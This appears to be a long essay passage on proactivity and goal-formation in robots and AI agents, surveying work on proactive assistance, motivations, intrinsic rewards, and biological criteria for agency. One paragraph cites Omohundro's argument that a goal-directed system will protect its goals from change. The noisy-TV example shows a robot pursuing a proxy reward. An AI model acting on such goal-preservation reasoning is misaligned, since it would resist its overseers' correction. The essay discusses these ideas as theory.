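The researchers ran this single invented scenario at a console, with no physical robot or real person. They also supplied the model behind the predictions and set how desirable each state was. The water bottle scored 0.5 and the dishes 0.4, partly because of a fixed adjustment they chose to put the two methods on one scale. As they point out, the robot would have cleaned the dishes first if they had rated dirty dishes as worse. The run shows that the two kinds of reasoning can be combined, but it didn't test whether people would want the help.

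### Help that nobody asked for

Grosinger argues that a proactive agent must also decide when *not* to act, because unwanted help can be worse than none. Grosinger imagines two bad colleagues: Mr. Slow-witted, who needs to be told every step of a job, and Ms. Heavy-handed, who follows her own idea of the job regardless of what anyone else thinks. A machine that acted on every prediction would be like Ms. Heavy-handed.

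Suppose a phone rings while its owner is busy. A robot could bring it to him at once or tell him later that he missed a call. Grosinger distinguishes predicting how the world will develop by itself from simulating the results of the robot's possible actions. The robot needs both here, because it can learn from the ringing only that someone is calling, not whether an interruption would be worse than a missed call. If it compares these outcomes and leaves the phone where it is, it has decided not to act. A thermostat in a warm room also does nothing, but only because it has no other option at that temperature.

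Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, sort robot helpers into three levels by how much the robot has to work out for itself:

- At level 0, reactive assistance, the robot knows the person's goal and how the person will go about it.
- At level 1, collaborative assistance, it knows the goal but has to infer the person's way of working.
- At level 2, unprompted assistance, it knows neither and has to infer both from what it sees and has seen before.

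Patel and Chernova use "reactive" in an unusual sense. They would call a level 0 robot reactive even if it could plan a hundred moves ahead, because it has all the information it needs. The levels measure how little the robot has been told, not whether an outside event starts its actions.

Patel and Chernova argue that researchers have often tested level 2 robots too leniently, by comparing their actions with a fixed record of what people did. In real life, a robot's mistakes change what happens next. If it puts a cereal bowl in the wrong cupboard, somebody has to find it, and the robot then sees behaviour that is new to it. Patel and Chernova therefore simulated three households in which the user could accept what the robot did, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. A language model played the user in one version, and the user followed a script in a second.

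Two earlier methods had scored above 0.6 on the fixed records, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong actions and missed opportunities. With the language-model user, their scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002. The second method created more work than it saved, a net increase of about 160% over the number of actions the user would have taken with no robot. Asking a language model directly what to move next did slightly worse. That model was gpt-4o-mini, a small one from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

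Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, saved a net 17.7% of the user's actions. It groups past actions into goals such as making a cereal breakfast, learns when and in what order the user usually does things, and acts only when its confidence is high enough. If the user undoes something, the robot waits before trying it again. GAP disrupted 11.7% of the user's actions, for instance by leaving an object in the wrong place. An ideal robot that was given the user's next actions in advance, but could act only one step ahead, saved 44.4%.

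GAP was less accurate when it acted for goals that the user had not yet begun. With the language-model user, 53% of those actions were right, compared with 62% of the actions that helped with a current goal. These results come from simulated users, and Patel and Chernova say they should be tested with real people. The results still suggest that taking more unprompted actions is not the difficult part of being proactive, since the robots that caused the most trouble took many of them.

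### Is a prediction a stimulus?

The hiking robot gave its warning before any hail had fallen, and the hail might never fall. The hail therefore cannot be the stimulus, though someone who thinks that all action is reaction might say that the robot just reacted to the hail it predicted. Kenton and colleagues mention a description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, but they add that this happens through the agent's model of the future, which exists in the present.

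The prediction came before the warning and helped cause it, but it was inside the robot, and a stimulus in either sense has to come from outside. If "stimulus" also covered internal events, the term would be even less informative than it is in the wide sense.

The combined system repeats its reasoning only when the state of the world changes, so the robot warned the hiker when it did because she had just picked up the compass. Buyukgoz and colleagues contrast proactive machines with those that respond to requests or external events, yet an external event set off this warning. The event explains the warning's timing but very little else, since picking up a compass gives no reason to mention hail. If a programmer made the robot repeat its reasoning every minute, it could give the same warning with no outside trigger.

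A harder objection is that a simple rule could produce the same behaviour. Suppose another robot has no model of the future, only the instruction "if the sky is cloudy and the compass is packed, warn about hail". In this scenario it would give the same warning at the same moment. Grosinger would call this second robot reactive, but a critic could fairly ask what the predicting robot has that it lacks.

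The rat experiments suggest a way to tell the two robots apart. Suppose the hiker is a meteorologist who wants to stand in the hail and photograph it, and somebody updates both robots' records of her preferences. The predicting robot recalculates, foresees nothing she would want to avoid, and keeps quiet. The robot with the rule warns her anyway, like a rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. A programmer could add a rule for meteorologists, and if there were a rule for every possible case, the robots would behave identically. But the programmer would have to foresee every case to write those rules, whereas the predicting robot does this for itself.

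People are sometimes like the robot with the rule. A walker who has checked the forecast every Saturday for years may check it even when she has already cancelled her walk. She used to check because she didn't want to get wet. Now she may just do it out of habit, although it still looks like foresight to anyone watching.

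## Where an agent's goals come from

The hiking robot worked out for itself that hail was likely, but the researchers had already decided that hail was bad. Some people think a machine with initiative should also form its own goals, not just find clever ways to reach goals that somebody gave it.

To meet the stronger demand, a goal must be more than a means to somebody else's goal. A machine can come up with a goal that nobody mentioned and still fall short of this. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes a warehouse robot that detects a critically low battery and sets itself the goal of going to a charging station. Nobody told it to go, but it needs the power to carry on with the work its owners gave it. Planning programs routinely form goals like this. A chess program may aim to win a bishop, but only because its programmers built it to win games.

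### Motives and a coffee cup

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, divided things into three nested classes. An object is anything with features and a set of actions, such as a white china cup that can hold liquid. An agent is an object that serves at least one goal, even if the goal belongs to somebody else. The cup becomes an agent when a man uses it to store coffee, and a rock becomes one when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. An autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations.

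Few people would call a cup an agent, since it takes in no information, but it can still get a goal from the man using it for coffee. If he is fetching the coffee for his boss, he got the goal from her. The chain has to start with somebody who didn't get the goal from anyone else. Luck and d'Inverno start it with motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead to goals and don't come from anything else. Greed, for instance, doesn't describe a particular state of the world, but it may give somebody a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

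Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a robot on a car production line, with motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Its goals are normally to attach tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may replace these with the goal of recharging, and if it has worked so long that it might overheat, it can adopt the goal of pausing. They call the robot autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it. Ordinary programs don't qualify, because they lack motivations and can rarely change their goals without a programmer.

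The 1995 paper left open how motivations produce goals. A later chapter that Luck and d'Inverno wrote with Steve Munroe, also called *Autonomy*, describes a simple method. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary, and the strongest one can control what the agent does. Suppose the robot's motivation to achieve has a fixed strength of 0.6, while its hunger is 0.2 after a full charge and rises by 0.1 an hour. For the first few hours it fits tyres. After five hours its hunger has reached 0.7, so it looks for a goal that would reduce it and chooses recharging.

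The robot chooses this goal by searching a repository of known goals for the one that would do most for its motivations. "Generating" a goal is therefore close to picking one from a list. If an engineer wrote the list, the robot decides when to recharge, but the engineer made recharging one of its possible goals.

### Taking on somebody else's goal

People get many of their goals from others too. A bookkeeper balances his employer's accounts, and it would be odd to say he gives up his autonomy by doing so. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, analysed how an agent can take on other agents' goals and remain autonomous. He distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. A courier who can choose her route but not her deliveries has only executive autonomy.

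Castelfranchi's design protects an agent from influence with two filters, one for beliefs and one for goals. Suppose one firm's software assistant asks another firm's assistant to move a meeting because its user is ill. The second assistant first decides whether the claim is relevant and credible. It then decides whether to adopt the goal of moving the meeting, which it does only if this would serve a goal it already has, such as keeping a customer. The offer of a discount might give it a reason to move the meeting, but not to believe that anybody is ill. Promises and threats can't change another agent's beliefs, a principle Castelfranchi called the Pascal law.

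He called the condition on goals "self-interested goal adoption", but it doesn't require selfishness. His slides for a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), give several reasons an agent may take on another's goal. It may do so for private gain, like Adam Smith's butcher and baker, because both agents depend on each other for a goal they share, or, more rarely, simply for the other's sake. In each case the agent has the goal because it believes the other agent has it.

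Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe likewise hold that an autonomous agent adopts goals voluntarily. Michael can ask Steve to help him write a paper, and Steve can refuse, whereas a cup can't refuse tea. (They add that if Steve incapacitated Mark and used him as a hat stand, Mark would be serving the goal of holding hats without having adopted it.)

Castelfranchi's condition can't explain an agent's first goals. As *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) states it, an agent adopts a goal only if it believes that the goal will help it achieve others it already has. An agent with no goals would therefore have no reason to adopt any. The same paper proposes that a program which merely follows rules could discover that its behaviour looks as if it had goals, and become goal-directed by adopting those goals. But under Castelfranchi's condition, the program would have no reason to adopt them.

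An agent's first goals must therefore come from somewhere other than adoption. Castelfranchi's slides list several sources, including evolution, a designer, and someone who imposes goals from outside. Agents can also learn new ends, for instance when something they did as a means becomes worth doing for itself. The bookkeeper might have started cello lessons to get out of the house and then come to love playing.

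### Rewarding a machine for learning

A designer can give a machine a motive that isn't tied to a particular task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer rewards the program for doing well at a task, such as scoring points in a game. With intrinsic motivation, the reward depends on what the program is learning. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish knowledge-based motives, which concern prediction, from competence-based motives, which concern control.

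One knowledge-based motive rewards the agent for being surprised. The agent predicts what it will observe, and its reward is the prediction error E, meaning how far the prediction was from what happened:

reward = E

This makes it seek out things it can't yet predict. Another motive rewards learning progress, which is how much the error has fallen with practice:

reward = E(earlier) − E(recent)

Suppose a robot can flip a light switch, roll a ball, or watch a screen full of static.

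| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rolling the ball | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If the designer rewards prediction error, the robot will sit in front of the static, which it will never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. If the designer rewards learning progress, the robot will play with the ball, even if the designer didn't know there was a ball in the room. Once the robot can predict the ball as well as it predicts the switch, its error will stop falling, and it will move on to something else.

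### Machines that set their own exercises

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates, pursues and learns to master its own goals. They describe a goal as a representation of something in the future, and conclude that behaviour that depends on goals is proactive rather than reactive. For a program, they define a goal as a compact description, such as "find a red object or a wooden one", and a function that measures progress towards it. Without this function, an agent could invent goals but couldn't tell whether it had reached them, so it would have nothing to learn from.

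*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an agent that draws a goal from a distribution over possible goals at the start of each training episode. Its policy then chooses actions based on both the goal and the situation, and its own reward function scores the result.

Learning progress can also guide the choice of goal. Suppose a robot stacks two blocks successfully 95% of the time, a rate that hasn't changed lately. Its success with three blocks has risen from 20% to 45%, and it has never managed to stack twelve. It will practise with three, where it is improving fastest. When it can stack three reliably, four may offer the most progress. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes this as a self-made curriculum from easier goals to harder ones.

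An agent with thousands of possible goals can't try each one often enough to measure its progress. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), an agent built on a language model instead predicts its learning progress, even for goals it has never seen. This method let the agent master every goal in a test environment called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts supplied extensive knowledge. The agent also learned to group goals, and its groups worked about as well as those defined by experts. But Little-Zoo supplied the goals, and the agent only chose which ones to practise.

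*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that sets its own tasks in ordinary language. A user can still give it prompts and feedback, but the agent decides which task to attempt. Anything it can describe could become a task, so it doesn't need a list. The paper claims only that such agents *appear* to choose their own goals, because the program is bounded while its behaviour seems not to be. A sceptic could add that the model learned what counts as a worthwhile task from human writing.

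Colas and colleagues point out that engineers can often make an agent autotelic by moving the external process that gives it goals inside the agent. Whether the goals come from inside therefore depends on where somebody draws the agent's boundary, as with the backup program and its scheduler. It matters more whether the goals depend on what the agent has learned. The block-stacking robot tries four blocks because it has mastered three, and a robot with different experience would try something else.

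### Needs and set points

Hunger suggests another way for a machine to acquire goals. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory of animal learning in 2014 called homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to the state it needs. Each need has a set point, h*. The drive D is the distance between the set point and the body's present level, h, and the reward is the reduction in that distance. For a single need, in simplified form:

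D = |h* − h|

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's set point for energy is 100 units and its level is 60. A meal worth 30 units reduces the distance from 40 to 10, so the reward is 30. A second identical meal takes the animal to 120, increasing the distance from 10 to 20, so the reward is −10. The same food has a different value because the animal's internal state has changed.

An animal can also learn to act before a need arises. Alcohol injections cool a rat's body, and after several of them, the rat may begin to warm itself when it gets a signal that another is coming. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the rat has learned to prevent its temperature from departing from its set point.

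In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) bases proactive behaviour in machines on needs like these. He divides an agent's environment into the World, which is everything outside the agent, and the Self, which is the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge. A reactive module deals with changes in the World, while a proactive module monitors the Self to check that certain operating conditions still hold, such as enough battery charge. Other conditions concern safety and security, keeping skills and knowledge up to date, and acceptance by other agents.

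When a condition fails, the proactive module generates a set of goals that could restore it. Sifakis calls this set a meta-goal. If the battery is low, the goals might be to recharge at station A, recharge at station B, or replace the battery. The module checks which goals are feasible and allowed under the relevant norms, then selects the most useful one and passes it to the reactive module to carry out. Sifakis compares this to a hungry person deciding whether to cook, order a meal or go to a restaurant.

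Sifakis draws the line between reactive and proactive in an unusual place. His reactive module predicts how the World may develop and plans ahead like a chess player, so a warning about hail would be reactive, while a trip to the charger would be proactive. The boundary between World and Self is not always clear. In one of his examples, a factory robot with faulty sensors delivers packages to the wrong places, and the other agents stop trusting it. The robot might then request a sensor check or offer to make test deliveries. Sifakis treats this loss of trust as a problem with the Self, although the change is in the other agents' opinion of the robot.

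Sifakis presents his architecture as a theoretical model, so it is not evidence of what a working machine would do. The agent also needs its operating conditions for its mission, so recharging is still a means to somebody else's end. An experiment like outcome devaluation could distinguish this kind of recharging from hunger as Luck and d'Inverno describe it. Suppose a robot knows that its owners have permanently cancelled all its work. It no longer has a reason to recharge if it did so only in order to work, but it will keep going back to the charger if hunger is a separate motive. An engineer would still have put the hunger there, and some people think that only needs that keep an organism alive can give it goals of its own.

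### Did the designer choose the goal?

One objection to all these machines is that somebody chose their motives, so their goals are still given to them. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe themselves make a similar point. By their definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but designers can build in motivations that constrain and guide its behaviour. Another paper, *Autonomy*, describes most robots as automatic but not autonomous, because they are not independent of their designers' control.

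People don't choose their first motives either. A baby is hungry and curious before she can choose anything, and her family and teachers then influence what she comes to want. Castelfranchi's slides list evolved and designed goals under the same heading, as inborn or given. If a goal can't be an agent's own when it grows out of a motive that came from outside, then nobody has any goals of their own, which is Strawson's regress again.

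One difference is that engineers have purposes and evolution does not, but whether somebody intended a motive doesn't settle whose it is. A daughter whose parents raised her to want to run the family shop may really want to run it. Conversely, a medicine may give a man a craving to gamble that nobody intended and that he feels has nothing to do with him.

An agent's goals can also differ from the purpose behind its motives. Natural selection presumably favoured affection for small children because it helped people's own descendants to survive. A couple who adopt a baby feel that affection, but they aren't trying to pass on their genes. Similarly, the designer of the robot in front of the static rewarded prediction error so that it would explore, but it stopped exploring and watched the static instead. Nobody chose that goal. This is a weak example of initiative, but it shows that a designer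 can choose a machine's motives without choosing its goals.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that something has to set any system in motion and that autonomous systems begin with goals they have been given. It calls a system an "agent" only if it can develop new goals while pursuing those. For example, an individual may learn from its peers to crack open certain objects, then try to crack open other kinds that it has never seen them attempt. Nobody can fully predict the new goals, because they depend on the individual's experience. By this standard, the tyre robot adds very little to what its designer gave it, the block-stacking robot adds somewhat more, and the bookkeeper has had forty-six years to add to what he was given.

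The designer objection is stronger when it is about control after the machine exists. Parents gradually lose control over what their children want, but a company can usually replace a robot's curiosity with a desire to tidy overnight, whatever the robot has learned. This difference doesn't depend on who chose the original motives. Still, protection from interference isn't enough to make goals self-generated. If an engineer locked the backup program so that nobody could change it, it would still only copy files.

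### Revising one's own motives

A person can sometimes change her own motives. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. His second want is what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, a desire about which desire to act on. Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. The tyre robot is a wanton, because it acts on its strongest motivation and has no preference about which one that should be.

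A program could have something like Frankfurt's structure. In their chapter, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe a distinction by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, between first-order motives, which specify goals, and second-order motives, which generate new motives or resolve conflicts between existing ones. Suppose the robot watching static also has a motive to become more capable. When it notices that it has learned nothing for hours, it has a reason to revise its other motive, and it changes its reward from prediction error to learning progress.

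The robot's reason was the motive to become more capable, which an engineer supplied. If the robot revises that motive too, it will need another motive to judge it by. But the robot may never revise its motive to become more capable. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that judges everything by its goals will usually protect those goals from change, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Higher-order desires only lengthen the regress and don't explain where an agent's motives ultimately come from.

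Gary Watson raised a related problem for Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is just another desire, so it is not clear why it should represent what a person really wants any better than the desire it is about. A third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can identify so decisively with one of her desires that there is no point in asking about higher orders. He also held that it doesn't matter how she came to identify with it. His account can therefore stop the regress about whether she endorses her desires now, but it leaves open where they came from.

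Motives need not have a highest order. A woman may decide that her ambition is bad for her family, then conclude years later that she has been unfair to herself, and later still that her idea of fairness was too rigid. She can revise each motive in light of the others, and after enough revisions, little of what she started with may be left. The causes of her motives still lie ultimately outside her, but no parent or teacher chose the motives she ended up with.

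Frankfurt treats the origins of an agent's motives as irrelevant, which leads to an awkward case. An engineer could build a robot that wants to recharge and fully approves of wanting to. If that approval counts as identification, the robot identifies with its desire as fully as any person does. Many people would say that the engineer has only given it two motives instead of one.

One way to examine such approval is to see whether it responds to new information. Suppose the student who has heard from a very young age that she should do mathematics learns that her parents only wanted to outdo the neighbours. If she reconsiders and this information can change her mind, she is doing something that a robot with fixed approval cannot do, though her parents may well have taught her to reconsider things too.

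## The claim that only living things act on their own account

An engineer could probably build a robot that reconsiders its goals when it learns something new. Some biologists and philosophers would still say that the goals aren't the robot's own, because nothing is at stake for it. A living thing has to keep acting to stay alive, and they think goals ultimately come from this need. Their argument is the best-developed modern case that initiative differs in kind from reaction, and it doesn't rely on chance or unmoved movers.

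### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) first describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They hope nobody will dispute this description, and they draw three conditions from it, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form one workplace only because people have an interest in grouping them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this regress by requiring a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions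 produce the membrane, and most of those reactions would stop without it. This is a serious answer to the problem of where an agent ends, because a cell has its membrane even without an observer, whereas the autonomy of Turing's five-unit machine depended on where somebody drew its boundary.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity in its exchange with the environment. One might expect the source to be whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics may not help either, since a man diving off a cliff and a man falling off it follow nearly the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In simplified form:

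dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations give the rate at which each changes, and both rates depend on both states, so the agent and environment have symmetrical roles. The third equation is asymmetric because the agent's state changes p, one of the conditions that shape the exchange, such as whether the diver is standing on rock. The diver's leg muscles turn standing into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition like p or as an ordinary variable, so this part of their definition still depends partly on the observer.

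Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions, because she isn't trying to achieve anything with them. A planet's motion can't succeed or fail in this sense, because it always follows the law of gravity. In the simplest agents, the standard comes from persistence, because the network of processes can continue only under some conditions.

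### A bacterium and a thermostat

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. It makes its own parts, including its membrane. It swims by rotating filaments called flagella, and it changes how often they reverse direction as the sugar concentration changes. It also needs the sugar, so swimming the wrong way is a failure for the bacterium, regardless of what an observer would prefer.

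The table lists the cases that Barandiaran and colleagues consider and adds the thermostat, which they do not discuss.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
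| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |

A factory made the thermostat, and its parts would last just as well if it were never used. It may count as a source of activity, since its switch determines whether the furnace heats the room. But if the room drops to five degrees, only the family suffers. Barandiaran and colleagues advise against treating a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside.

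The bacterium is still reacting to a stimulus in the narrow sense, because it changes how it swims when the sugar concentration around it changes. The nightly backup needs no such stimulus, but it fails the test because it copies files for somebody else's benefit. The three conditions therefore concern whose purpose an action serves, not whether something triggered it, so a system can react to a stimulus and still act on its own account.

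Reflexes are a harder case. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat useful behaviour produced by a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism. A blink protects the eye, but it isn't clear that the whole person is regulating anything.

A bacterium will die without sugar, but it doesn't obviously follow that it *ought* to get some. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and few people would say that it ought to stay lit. Defenders of the claim would probably reply that a bacterium changes course when sugar runs low, whereas a flame does nothing different when the wax does. The difference is real, but no experiment on bacteria seems able to show that it turns a need into a norm. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, also finds a problematic ambiguity in how philosophers of this school define value and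 norm.

Survival doesn't explain everything people do either, since the bookkeeper would live just as long without a cello. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that a system may also work to maintain its habits or the coherence of its behaviour. They conclude that being alive is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its exchange with its surroundings, but may not be necessary. They also think robots could help researchers study agents that maintain habits instead of a metabolism. The claim that *only* living things act on their own account therefore needs further premises.

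### Jaeger's three differences

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that programs differ from organisms in three ways and are extremely unlikely to become agents within the present framework of AI research.

Jaeger's main premise is that organisms make themselves. A cell's basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's goals come from people, even if they are as general as finding patterns in a large body of text. He adds that a program doesn't have to spend energy to persist, since somebody can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works.

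One reply is to build a robot with real energy needs. A robot that must find a charger before its battery runs out has more at stake than a stored program does. In the 2000s, engineers in Bristol went further and built robots called EcoBots that got their electricity from food such as dead flies. (Living microbes inside the robots digested the flies, so a defender of Jaeger could say that the only agents on board were the microbes.)

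Laboratories routinely freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. If a frozen bacterium can become an agent again when it thaws, then being able to stop and restart doesn't disqualify a robot. This counters a reply Jaeger could make, that a robot with a flat battery is only waiting for somebody to recharge it, whereas a starved animal is dead. The robot does lack self-manufacture, because it uses electricity only to run its parts and can't make them, as a bacterium makes its own from food.

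Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate even this. Researchers have long been able to produce self-copying patterns in cellular automata, which are grids whose squares change according to the state of their neighbours. Some programs can also rewrite their own rules. But he argues that such a simulation would probably remain incomplete and would lack the right connection with matter. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read them, so the "software" makes the "hardware" that runs it, whereas computer engineers deliberately keep the two apart. Jaeger thinks a program would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals to overcome this.

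Whether anyone can build a machine that makes and repairs all its own parts is an empirical question. Jaeger expects that a machine with general intelligence, if one ever appears, will come from a biological laboratory. But building machines could not settle whether only a self-making system can have goals, because Jaeger would not count anything in another kind of system as a goal.

Jaeger's remaining premise is that programs exist in what he calls a small world and organisms in a large one. A program's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, all in a fixed format, so every problem it meets is well defined. In the large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism must first work out what the problem is. The small-world description fits a chess program well, but it's less convincing for a robot in a kitchen. The robot's camera delivers data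 in a fixed format, but nobody fixed in advance what will happen in front of it. Human eyes also deliver signals of a limited kind. Jaeger answers that an organism grows its own eyes while a robot's maker provides the camera, which brings the argument back to self-manufacture.

### Uses that nobody listed

A more ambitious argument, by a computer scientist and two biologists, concerns what machines can *do*. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to a particular agent. A step, for example, offers somebody the chance to climb. Their premises and conclusions are roughly these:

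1. General intelligence includes the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. A program can only combine, or draw conclusions from, what its original design and data already contain.
4. So no program can find a truly new use.
5. Organisms do find new uses.
6. So organisms can do things that no program can do, and no program can have general intelligence.

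The claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object seems right. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or something to crack coconuts on. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that its corners will break a coconut, and the possible uses depend on what people will want in the future. But this is as true of people as of machines, and people still find new uses.

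The argument therefore depends on the claim that a program is limited to what its design and data already contain. Roli and colleagues illustrate this with a planning program. To work out that an engine block can open a coconut, the program needs the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare a program to a child with Lego bricks, who can build an enormous number of things, but only by fitting the bricks together in the ways they allow. If the child also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can list all the possibilities any more.

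"Contain" has two senses here. In the narrow sense, a program contains a use if somebody wrote that use, or a rule for it, into the program. Read this way, the claim is testable, and it looks false. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players in a game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The players earned rewards for hiding or finding, but none for using objects. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, a use of the box that the researchers had not planned for.

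Roli and colleagues would probably say that the simulated physics contained the ride from the start. They make a similar point about Avida, a program in which digital "organisms" compete for resources, copy themselves and evolve. Some evolved to live off others, but Roli and colleagues say they could exploit a food source only because the simulation allowed it to be food. They also argue that what deep-learning programs discover is implicit in their data and training.

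In this wide sense, a program contains anything that follows from its design, its world and its inputs. The claim is true of every program more or less by definition, but it no longer distinguishes programs from animals. Roli and colleagues mention New Caledonian crows, which solve problems in several steps by improvising with tools. If physical laws govern a crow's brain and surroundings, a new trick may follow from them in the same way. Roli and colleagues would deny this because they think organisms keep producing possibilities that nobody could have specified beforehand, even in principle, but that reply assumes the difference they set out to prove.

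They also consider a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this matters more than discovering that the block can slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks. This is a real difficulty for a robot that learns only from final success. A robot rewarded for learning progress might do better, because it could have played with the block and discovered its sharp corners before it saw a coconut. Roli and colleagues would object that a designer chose the reward. The designer's choice may matter for whose goal the robot has, but it doesn't stop the robot from finding a new use for the block.

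One could test the practical part of the argument by giving robots, crows and children unfamiliar objects and problems, and counting how many of each find uses that nobody had shown them. If machines did badly for decades, Roli and colleagues' argument would look stronger. They already cite similar evidence from artificial life, saying that every evolutionary simulation so far has eventually stopped producing real novelty. But this doesn't show why the simulations stopped. The simulated worlds may have been too small or too simple, for instance, and the only way to find out is to build richer ones.

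Another of their premises is that programs have no "freedom from immediacy" because a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs. If "inputs" means only present inputs, this is wrong about any machine with memory. If it also includes past inputs and the machine's design, something similar could be true of a deterministic animal.

Roli and colleagues also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture everything an organism might do. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal theory of arithmetic leaves out some truths, but add that such gaps rarely matter to mathematicians in practice. If the gaps in a program's abilities mattered just as rarely, the program might differ from an organism in principle and still handle almost anything an organism could.

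### Knowledge from acting

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell reaches a more cautious conclusion. In *Free Agents* (2023), he describes intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in new and uncertain situations, with limited time, energy and experience. To do this, an animal has to know what causes what, and he argues that it can't learn this just by watching. Night always follows day, but day doesn't cause night. To test whether one thing causes another, somebody has to prevent the first and see whether the second still happens.

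Mitchell concludes from this that a system which only receives data will not develop general intelligence; it also has to act on the world and see what changes. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers build an intelligent machine and then decide whether to give it initiative. But his argument doesn't restrict agency to living things, because he thinks robots, or software acting in simulated environments, might meet the requirement.

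His premise about causes can be tested, and it may be too strong. A medical student can learn that a vaccine prevents measles by reading about a trial that other people ran. The trial required someone to intervene, but that person didn't have to be the student. A program that learns from text could in principle learn from other people's experiments in the same way. It may still need to act for itself when nobody has run the experiment, as with a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

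### Agency as a set of abilities

Functionalists think something is an agent because of what its parts do, not what they are made of or how they came about. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, argues that some programs that learn from rewards already meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers to rate each system on several scales, including how goal-directed it is and how well it plans.

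The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton take a similar approach. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- It can represent its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it.
- It can have goals and direct its resources towards them.
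- It can estimate how valuable the results of its actions will be.
- It can choose and start actions on that basis.
- It can plan a series of actions and keep track of them.
- It can learn when results differ from what it expected.
- It can do these things more or less independently of outside control.

A motion-sensitive light has hardly any of these. Chai and Railton give two examples of low-level agents that have several. A sponge larva has no proper nervous system, but it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a good place to settle on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room, set off from time to time to check for dust, and switch itself on or off as the dust level varies.

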